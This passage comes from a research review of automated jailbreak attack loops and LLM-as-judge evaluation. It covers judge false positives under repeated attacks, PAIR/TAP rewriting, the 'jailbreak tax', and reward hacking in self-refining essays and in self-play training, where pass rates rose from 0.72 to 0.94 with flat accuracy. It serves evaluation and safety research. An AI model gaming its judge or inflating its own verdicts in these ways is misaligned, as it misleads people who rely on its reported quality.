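Gong and colleagues suggest that this refinement method also explains why X-Teaming withstood D-Judge better than the other attacks, since it turns individual scores into more general advice, which may reduce the effect of some errors. X-Teaming kept the highest success rate, but it lost 77% of its successes, compared with 79% for another attack that used a different refinement method. The method may therefore not have made much difference.

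*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of advice. In this study, a language model adjusted a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins. After each batch of 96 measurements, the model received either a detailed diagnostic report or a single score. In both cases, a separate rule kept changes to the predictor only if they improved its accuracy in cross-validation, a check on data held back from fitting. Average prediction quality differed by only 0.0006 between the two, on a scale where the full system scored 0.590. Repeated feedback also had no detectable advantage over one recommendation at the start. These results don't prove that the alternatives are equally good, but there was no sign that the detailed reports helped.

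*Form, Not Content?* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that repair code. The criticism given to the models drew on 1,920 real program runs, but its effect was indistinguishable from that of a placebo in the same format, whether the criticism went into the prompt or into the model's weights.

Two attack papers from October 2026 differ on whether more detailed feedback helps an attack. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method with more detailed judge feedback succeeded more often than earlier methods at an equal query budget, but the method also changed how the attack searched. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found no measurable benefit from structured failure analysis, but it tested only 50 requests and success was already close to its ceiling. Both results are compatible with detailed feedback being useful, useless or useful only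 on hard requests.

### Depending on feedback without beating retries

The D-Judge results don't show how an attack loop would compare with independent retries. In a hypothetical case, ten independent retries might succeed on 70% of requests, ten rounds of revision on 60%, and the same ten rounds with false feedback on 15%. The loop would depend heavily on its feedback, since false feedback lowers its success rate by 45 percentage points, but the attacker would still do better with independent retries.

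An attack loop can depend on feedback and still do worse than repeated fresh attempts. Revisions inherit bad ideas from earlier drafts, and the loop needs a good signal to escape them, whereas a fresh attempt needs no signal. Feedback may not fully make up for this disadvantage. The Gemini experiment, in which repeating the first turn beat adaptive attacks, is consistent with this explanation.

Random variation can also partly replace planned search. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of varying an attack over repeated runs, with the same refinement and flow control. One used a different planned strategy for each run, while the other repeated a single strategy with high randomness. The repeated strategy reached high success rates sooner, but the two eventually performed about equally well. Both still used feedback within each run, so this isn't a full comparison with independent retries.

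Gong and colleagues did not test independent retries against D-Judge. An attacker who used the same judge to decide when to stop retrying would probably do worse too, as the earlier example of ten unrelated attempts suggests. But the attacker could make all ten attempts and have a person read the replies afterwards. The scores would then not affect what the attacker tried, and that person could still recognise a success because the rewrites mostly preserve the meaning.

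## Attack loops that satisfy the judge and miss the goal

D-Judge misleads an attacker's judge on purpose, but judges also make mistakes when nobody interferes, and an attack loop tends to collect them.

### How repeated tries collect false positives

Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful. If an attack draws 100 independent harmless replies to one request, the judge will mislabel at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one such label counts as a success, the attack will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests without producing a single harmful reply.

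Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general formula for a false-positive rate f and K tries:

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

If the judge's error rate f is 1%, 50 tries produce a false success on 39.5% of requests. This figure comes from the earlier formula for success in repeated attempts, with f in place of the attack's success rate. More tries therefore raise both real and false successes, and the total doesn't distinguish between them. This problem affects independent retries as much as revision.

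The chance of a false success depends partly on who chooses the reply that the judge grades. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two setups, one where the same judge picks the best of many replies and grades it, and one where a separate scorer picks the reply. In the example above, a separate scorer would give the judge only one of the 100 harmless replies. If the scorer's errors were unrelated to the judge's, the chance of a false success would fall from 63% to 1%.

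Real errors are rarely this independent. The judge's 1% error rate might come entirely from 2% of requests, on which it passes half of all harmless replies. A hundred retries would then produce false successes on only about 2% of requests. Revision could produce more false successes than retrying, because a loop that follows the score can drift towards replies the judge overrates, including ones that fresh attempts would seldom produce.

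Extra attempts also leave a harder set of requests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes this for programming tasks, where human-written tests passed some programs with subtle bugs. False positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though the attempts were independent. Easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, and programs that passed were more likely to be wrong on the harder tasks that remained.

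The same thing can happen in an attack. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests produce a harmful reply half the time and the other 70 never do. The judge passes every harmful reply and 1% of harmless ones, and the attack stops at the first pass. With one try per request, the attack records about 16 successes, of which 15 are real. With 100 tries, it records about 74, of which 30 are real. The judge's precision, the share of its passes that are correct, has fallen from 95% to 40%, although the judge is the same.

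Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote removes only the errors that vary from one call to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. In it, 40% of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts the same 90% of them on every call. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each call, and the rest have a 5% chance. With a single call, 56% of accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over many calls, this drops to 50%, because the wrong answers that usually passed now always pass.

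### Replies that comply without helping

Some of the best-known false positives are replies that don't refuse but contain nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translates requests into another language. They read the full replies and found most of them vacuous or incoherent.

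Their own evaluator, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. After rescaling the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of zero to refusals and to willing replies with no specific or convincing content. The StrongREJECT paper compared several judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies, using a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a judge that searched for refusal phrases overrated replies by 0.48, PAIR's judge overrated them by 0.15, and StrongREJECT was off by 0.01.

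The choice of judge still matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks with 50 requests on three small open-weight models and scored the results with three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's criteria. They also sent each unaltered request 100 times to one of the models, Llama 2.

| Procedure | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
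|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, three models | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Unaltered request, one try, Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaltered request, 100 tries, Llama 2 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks on two of the measures and last on the third. The measures define success differently, so a gap between them doesn't prove that one is wrong, but here the replies largely settle the question. Of 50 final replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids every refusal phrase without helping with the request.

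The last two rows show the effect of repetition without any attack. An informal reading of the replies put the true rate after 100 tries at about 42%, so much of the rise was probably real, though the two more lenient measures overstated it by a lot. Whoever read them used personal judgement rather than fixed criteria, and nobody had checked how accurate Qwen3 was at this task. Qwen3 also guided PAIR's revisions, so PAIR's 20.7% may be too high.

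### Judges tested on what attacks produce

A judge that agrees well with people on a fixed sample may still do badly on the replies that a search selects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines this using 6,642 hand-labelled replies from 100 requests, four open-weight targets and five attack methods. The attacks ranged from repeating the plain request to PAIR and a sampling method with up to 10,000 tries per request. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges built for safety evaluation.

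Part of the sample was balanced so that half of the replies were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges often did little better. For plain repeated requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of replies from a larger model. Moving the pass mark would not have solved the problem. Another judge scored a random harmful reply from Llama higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

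Human ratings of harmfulness also stayed roughly flat as the attacks went on optimising. The sample contained only replies that an earlier judge had flagged, which probably removed most refusals, so the ratings could stay flat even if the attacks were turning more and more refusals into answers. According to the appendix, attacks break down refusal rather than make the resulting answers more harmful. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so this part of the study doesn't show scores rising while harmfulness stays the same.

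The corrected success rates are better evidence of judge exploitation. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

In one comparison, the sampling attack had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one, as the 1% example would lead us to expect for a method that makes so many attempts. The correction is rough because it assumes that each reported success rests on one typical flagged reply. A request with several flagged replies is more likely to have at least one real success, so the researchers recommend collecting several instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies were truly harmful and the errors were independent, a set of five would include a harmful one 83% of the time. Collecting more flagged replies doesn't help, though, when a request produces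 only false positives.

The study is less informative about critique loops. It lists PAIR among the attacks that don't use judge feedback, even though PAIR's attacker revises its prompts based on a judge's scores. Comparing PAIR with the other attacks therefore doesn't show how much PAIR's loop exploits the judge.

Agreement among the four judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. For some requests, they were almost unanimous and usually wrong. The researchers also tested each judge on the replies that the other three had misjudged, and one judge got only 17% of these right. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, its accuracy should have stayed close to its usual level, so the judges evidently tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more judges of the same sort would do little to correct them.

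These results are weaker evidence about judges in general than the paper's title suggests. People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned version had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and the first judge flags those 100 along with 100 confusing harmless ones. A second judge that is right about the other 800 and guesses on the 200 flagged replies is 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the flagged replies.

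An attack loop, however, keeps and reports only the flagged replies, so those are the ones that matter. StrongREJECT can be almost unbiased on an ordinary sample and still flag many harmless replies after thousands of tries, because its average bias covers all replies, while a search selects for the judge's rare errors.

A judge can still be accurate on a hard sample. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also left out refusals, and their system reached 97.3% accuracy on 330 replies that they had labelled. It splits a reply into pieces, repeatedly extracts those relevant to the request, and judges only what remains. They counted a reply as a success only if it gave a complete, clear answer to the original question, which is easier to apply consistently than a scale on which partial compliance counts as harmful. But they designed both the judge and the labelling rule, all the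 replies came from one model, and no attack optimised against the judge. An attack loop that did so might find weaknesses in the judge that the 330 replies didn't expose.

### Rechecking successes with a panel

The study of three Anthropic models discussed earlier shows how much a second check can change an attack's measured success rate. Franco's panel of five judge models, with its four-vote rule, rechecked only the replies that a scorer had flagged during each attack. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged successes for PAIR on Opus 4.8, but 93.8% of those for tree search on Fable 5.1.

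In the first of these campaigns, the scorer must have flagged about 49% of all attempts, of which the panel upheld less than 8%. Each attempt could involve up to 96 replies, so even a scorer that seemed excellent on single replies could produce this result. If its errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 0.6% per reply would be enough to account for every success that the panel rejected.

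The number of tries can't fully explain the scorer's false positives. On the same model, the panel confirmed 55.2% of flagged successes for one-shot persuasion and 54.4% for tree search, which gets many more tries. If false positives simply accumulated with every reply, the tree search figure should have been clearly lower. The scorer may have erred more on some kinds of prompt, or its errors may have clustered on certain requests.

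The high confirmed share for tree search on Fable 5.1 is even harder to explain, because the target and the attacker were both different and this time the attacker also did the scoring. The panel upheld nearly all of the attacker's verdicts, even though a model scoring the results of its own prompts might be expected to be generous. With so many changes at once, the figure doesn't show that self-scoring is reliable.

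The panel can also be wrong. Its strictest member judged 20.0% of the 6,840 flagged attempts harmful, while the other four judged between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful, so some of the rejected successes may have been real. Requiring five votes instead of four cut the success rate on Opus 4.8 from 5.76% to 1.37% across the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every rule, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough and better when the rule required three or more. Changing the rule can therefore change the success rates without changing how two models compare, but sometimes it changes both.

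The panel saw only flagged attempts, so it could remove false positives but not recover successes the scorer had missed. There was no large human audit, but Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the substance anyway. Someone who read only the openings would have marked these verdicts as panel errors.

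### When the attack damages the answer

All of these checks depend on someone's opinion of a reply. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also deliberately ignore technical accuracy, so a cooperative reply counts as harmful even if its instructions would fail. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by attacking models that refused to answer questions with known answers.

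They made ordinary models refuse questions on harmless subjects, either by instructing them to or by training them on example refusals. The questions included 1,000 school-level math word problems, harder competition problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. The team then applied eight attacks and marked each answer right or wrong. The attacker never saw the correct answers, so those answers served as a held-out check.

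The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy before refusal was added − accuracy after the attack) / accuracy before refusal was added

Accuracy after the attack is calculated only over the questions that the model answered, so wrong answers lower it but unanswered questions don't.

Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the word problems without refusals, but after PAIR had persuaded it to answer, only about 8% of its answers were right. That is a tax of about 91%, close to the study's highest figure of 92%. Many-shot prompting, which puts many example questions and answers before the real question, caused little loss of accuracy. But it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions when the model had only been told to refuse, so it was not a better attack overall.

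A simple counter-instruction in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, restored the answers with no loss of accuracy, so the refusals themselves did not cause the damage. How often an attack succeeded was also not clearly linked to how much it reduced accuracy. Two attacks with similar success rates could therefore differ greatly in how useful they were to someone who needed correct answers.

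This is probably because PAIR rewrites the question until the target gives some answer. Its feedback covers whether the target cooperated, but doesn't penalise a rewrite that drops a number from the question or changes its meaning. Many-shot prompting leaves the question unchanged.

Selection can make this worse. Suppose half of the rewrites preserve the question and the target refuses 90% of them, while the other half lose something essential and the target refuses only 10%. Of the rewrites the target answers, 90% will be damaged. If these all lead to wrong answers, accuracy will be at most 10%, even though half of the attacker's rewrites were faithful. These numbers are invented, but they show how a loop can select mostly damaged questions even if it isn't designed to, because the target is more likely to answer a question that has drifted from the forbidden subject.

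The researchers also tried telling the attacker to change only the context and leave the question alone, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. TAP's attacker had a similar instruction, and TAP still reduced the model's accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest competition problems, compared with more than 80% for PAIR. The added context may distract the target, or the attacker may not follow the instruction reliably.

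The drop in accuracy was smaller in a more realistic test, which used a commercial model's existing safety training. The team reworded mathematics problems so that they sounded harmful, and kept only those that Claude 3.5 Haiku could solve when they were reworded in an equally odd but harmless way. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the problems, so a loop that checked only whether the model answered would have reported near-perfect success. The largest drop in accuracy for any attack was 26%.

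Wrong answers of this kind can be hard to spot. After one many-shot attack, a model wrote out a full calculation of a worker's pay over 20 shipments, but divided the shipments wrongly between pay rates and got a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. The reply was specific and quite convincing, and both qualities raise a StrongREJECT score.

Souly and colleagues also found that attacks which overcome refusals tend to reduce a model's abilities, both in a model without safety training and on harmless exam questions. Yet they rank PAIR among the most effective attacks they tested. The type of question may help explain this conflict. Their requests were open-ended, so a reworded request could still get a relevant reply, and their evaluator doesn't check every fact. A word problem has one right answer, and altering a single number ruins the problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues raise the related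 objection that questions in mathematics and biology may not represent real harmful requests. The 91% loss is therefore good evidence that a loop can satisfy its judge and miss the goal, but a poor estimate of how much PAIR would degrade other kinds of answer.

Later work with the same measure found much smaller losses in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Accuracy tended to fall more on tasks that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40% when it worked as an agent, so a small loss on exam questions may not mean a small loss on longer tasks.

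Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhu and colleagues used 28 fixed templates, 19 of which disguised the question with a code. A stronger model is better at decoding a disguised question, but no model can recover a number that an attacker has removed. None of the templates used a language model to rewrite the question, so their study doesn't show whether PAIR would do less damage to a newer target.

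Optimising an attack need not damage the answer. One attack, found by an automated search that altered only the text before the question, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. In a test on another model, versions that were better at evading the safety classifier did not reduce accuracy any further. The search changed nothing that the answer depended on, so its score could improve without making the answer worse.

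## Models that grade their own work

Judge exploitation doesn't need an attacker. It can also happen in a loop such as Self-Refine, where one model scores its own drafts.

### When the author marks the essay

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using personal essays for college applications. They started with 23 essays written by people and gave a language model two roles. As the judge, it scored the current essay from 1 to 10 on qualities such as style and depth, and suggested improvements. As the author, it used the scores and suggestions to rewrite the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. The same model played both roles in every run, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are both old models by now.

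Three people scored each version on the same rubric. No rater scored more than one version from a series, so they could not reward an essay for having improved. The team also used the same model as an offline judge, which received one essay at a time and had no influence on later drafts.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human readers gave similar scores to the original essays. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The paper plots this divergence but gives no single figure for its size. Human and model scores for grammar and punctuation, however, kept rising together.

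The researchers suspect that the author and the judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was also the same model but didn't have the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

Sharing conversation history seemed to affect the gap between the judge's scores and human scores. The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, but 23 essays in each setting could easily be too few to detect a smaller gap. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and human scores for its later drafts went up.

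In one of the paper's sample conversations, the scores only loosely followed changes in the text. GPT-3.5 reworded an essay's opening and added two sentences about leadership at the end, and the essay's score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, but the score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

Newer judges are also sensitive to what is in the conversation. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score, which was chosen at random. The note lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and only one of the eight models showed no clear effect. This shows that a judge with access to earlier scores doesn't assess the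 text afresh. The study tested only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show that a high one would raise ratings, as the essay results might suggest.

A model may also favour its own work. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations and adjusted for how able each model was and how lenient each judge was. All eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 percentage points on average. *K-Bench* (2026) made a similar adjustment and found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models on the K-Bench leaderboard. Grok 4.5 favoured its own work by only 0.11 points.

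In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 rated their own reasoning lower than other judges did, which seems to contradict this. But that comparison doesn't adjust for how strict each judge is, and a judge that is strict with everyone will look self-critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge in K-Bench and was still more lenient with itself.

Favouritism of this kind does not always mislead a loop. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a loop choosing among its own drafts would still choose the same one. The loop can choose a worse draft when the judge overrates some drafts more than others.

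### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026) studied what happens when such errors feed back into training in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions, then judged every answer without an answer key. Zhou paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected for the same question, and trained the model to make the accepted one more likely. After two rounds of this self-play, Zhou compared the model's final answers on 1,319 new questions with the correct answers, which were used only for this check.

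The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

The gap between these two measures depends on how often the model is right and on two kinds of judging error. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge passes most right answers and some wrong ones:

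pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Wrong answers that pass widen the gap, and right answers that fail narrow it. Zhou gives detailed error rates for one of the three runs. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036:

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.507

This matches the reported pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.209. After training, f was 0.906 and m was about 0.035. With the average accuracy of 0.202, these rates give a gap of about 0.72. The average gap over all three runs was slightly higher, at 0.735, because the run with the detailed rates had the least inflation.

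The untrained model already passed 65% of its own wrong answers, and training raised this to about 91%. More than two-thirds of the final gap therefore existed before any self-play.

Because f can't be more than 1 and m can't be less than 0, the identity also sets an upper limit:

gap ≤ 1 − a

At the starting accuracy of 0.209, the limit is 0.791, and the average gap reached 93% of it. If the bound is calculated from the model's current accuracy, it can't fail, because no pass rate exceeds 100%, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. The version that uses the starting accuracy could fail if training made the model less accurate. The bound is most useful for showing which models could overstate their accuracy the most. A model that is right 95% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than five percentage points, however lenient its judge.

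Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and requiring a fixed answer format. In a single run with normal reasoning on a related set of questions, the starting accuracy was 0.836 and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. On a set of factual questions where the model started at 0.893, the judge slightly understated the model's accuracy.

After training, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers with normal reasoning, so it would have given little protection to someone who received one. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept (0.164 × 0.54 is about 0.09).

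### Errors that other judges also accept

To check that the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead. The gap moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. The same training method with the judge's reward raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, Zhou tested whether training had only made it a more lenient judge. The original, untrained model judged answers from before and after the first round of training on a smaller set of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter, and they were tidy but contained faulty arithmetic.

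Other models accepted many of these answers too, as the rates from the same single run show.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Zhou attributes its failure to a blind spot that the judges share, but in the run shown here, the larger problem was that each judge accepted most of the wrong answers on its own. Even if their errors had been unrelated, judges with these individual rates would have unanimously accepted 47% of wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The overlap in their errors added about eight percentage points, and the panel did hardly better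 than Llama alone.

When the panel's unanimous verdict was the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three panel members accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Judges also share errors when nobody has trained a model against them, as the study of attack judges found. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth roughly

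k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

The formula also shows why adding similar judges soon stops helping: a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, or about 2.6 in Kohli's case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones and finds that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed doesn't remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) suggests that mixing families does help, because it finds a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between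 judges from different ones. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but it still outperformed every member. A panel can therefore be useful, but unanimous approval from ten similar judges is much weaker evidence than approval from ten independent ones.

### Answering before judging

Zhou first told the judge to work out the problem for itself and to reject an answer if it was unsure. After self-play, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question set. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to accept the answer it was grading only if the two matched. This cut the rate to 1.2%, or about one in 90 wrong answers. The judge could see the answer it was grading throughout.

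This works because a judge that really answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If s is its own accuracy on those questions, then

f ≤ 1 − s

Qwen3-4B got 93% of the questions right when it solved them without seeing another answer, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7%. Its actual rate of 71.9% suggests that the answer it was shown influenced its verdict, despite the instruction to work independently. A Llama judge improved similarly, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer first.

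Zhou concludes that the order of the steps makes the difference. But commit-first judging also replaces a free choice of score with a matching rule, so the order isn't the only change. A version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the other answer had a similarly low false-positive rate. In a later experiment, this version could write up to 2,048 tokens while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so some of the improvement in that experiment may have come from the higher limit.

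Weak independent evidence suggests that the order of explanation and score matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 software directories closer to reference scores. Four successive rewrites of the grading instructions did not help. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised exact matches from 23 to 28, but the original instructions had produced 25, so the overall gain was three directories. A model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

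The bigger limitation is that the judge must be able to solve the problem. In a separate test, Zhou had judges pick from 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then ran hidden tests on their choices. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between its approval and the test results narrowed from 0.38 to 0.23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which usually got its own solution wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

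The school mathematics result was also a favourable case. The judge could solve 93% of the questions, while the same model with its reasoning turned off answered about 20% correctly. Anyone with access to that judge could use its answers directly. When Zhou used the judge's independent solutions as the training reward, the false positives disappeared, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Commit-first judging is therefore better at preventing false progress than at producing real progress. It helps least on problems the judge can't solve, where people most need a reliable judge. It also needs a final answer that can be matched, which an essay doesn't have.

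### One conversation or many rounds of training

In both the essay and mathematics experiments, scores rose without the work improving. The essay loop never changed the model's weights, so each conversation affected one essay and nothing would have carried over to a new conversation. Self-play in the mathematics experiment did change the weights, so the model applied what it had learned to questions it had never seen. The essay study is therefore the closer guide to ordinary self-critique, while the mathematics study is the closer guide to systems that train on their own verdicts.

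Selection can widen the gap without revision or training. In Zhou's programming test, when the smallest model judged its own programs, picking the one it rated highest out of 16 instead of one at random raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59. The share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

A loop can also save its changes in a prompt. In a loop described by Wahi, models from a leading commercial family released in 2026 were used to rewrite the instructions for a system that reviewed contract clauses. A judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. After certain stock terms earned credit, the loop added a standard preamble full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding faulty clauses didn't change. The test sets were small, with between 9 and 100 cases each, but such a large increase without a matching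 improvement is hard to attribute to chance.

A mistake saved in a prompt carries over to every later case, as Wahi notes in the other paper. But people can read the prompt and restore an earlier version, whereas changed weights are much harder to inspect.

Longer training on self-generated rewards can make a model's accuracy collapse as well as inflate its score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes systems that treat a model's most common answer as the correct one. This can work well on small sets of problems, and in one case it raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. With larger training sets, the method eventually fails. In one run, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In Zhou's five-round runs, accuracy stayed flat instead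 of collapsing.

### Evidence from stronger models

Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, without any gain in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. Training a model on its own verdicts evidently doesn't always lead to exploitation, even with the same model and method.

Most research with more capable judges uses one model to write and another to judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write medical and scientific answers that satisfied checklists. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, decided which items each answer met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked its decisions but did not influence the training.

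The training judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. All three panel members rejected a growing share of the medical checklist items that the judge had newly credited, from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern as the smaller model when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

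A better judge helped a lot, but it couldn't make up for a poor checklist. Models that compared the answers without the checklist still rated the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that relatively weak models, given enough training, can learn to produce answers that mislead much stronger judges. Leading models also tend to grade generously even when the answers don't come from a model trained to mislead them. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human experts gave university-level proofs an average score of 0.795 out of 1, while most of the leading models scored them higher. GPT-5.2 Pro came closest to the experts, at 0.830.

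None of these studies repeats the essay experiment, with human readers in every round, on a current leading model. The training evidence is similarly limited. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The gap between a model's own grades and its actual performance is plausibly smaller for leading models, since they make fewer errors on a given task and the gap can't exceed their error rate. On harder tasks the error rate rises again, which leaves more room for exploitation.

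A little outside information can help a lot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, supplying correct answers to 20% of the training problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random. In another, the model's most common answers counted as correct only after a formal proof checker confirmed them, and training worked almost as well as it did with a full answer key.

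## Self-correction in mathematics and logic

A critic that rejects right answers can do more harm than one that accepts wrong answers, because the model may replace the right answers with wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer only wastes a round of revision. Many questions in mathematics and logic have a single right answer, so researchers can count both the mistakes that a model fixes and the ones it introduces.

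### Fixed and broken answers

The accounting is simple:

new accuracy = old accuracy + wrong answers fixed − right answers broken

Each term is a share of all the questions. If a model starts with 70 of 100 answers right, then corrects 8 wrong answers and changes 5 right ones to wrong, it ends with 73 right.

To see when revision pays, let a be the old accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks:

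new accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − ab

Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r is greater than ab, which means

r / b > a / (1 − a)

For self-correction to raise accuracy from 50%, a model must fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 90%, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the first rate must be more than nine times the second. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times the second.

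The same rule gives a break-even accuracy for any pair of rates:

break-even accuracy = r / (r + b)

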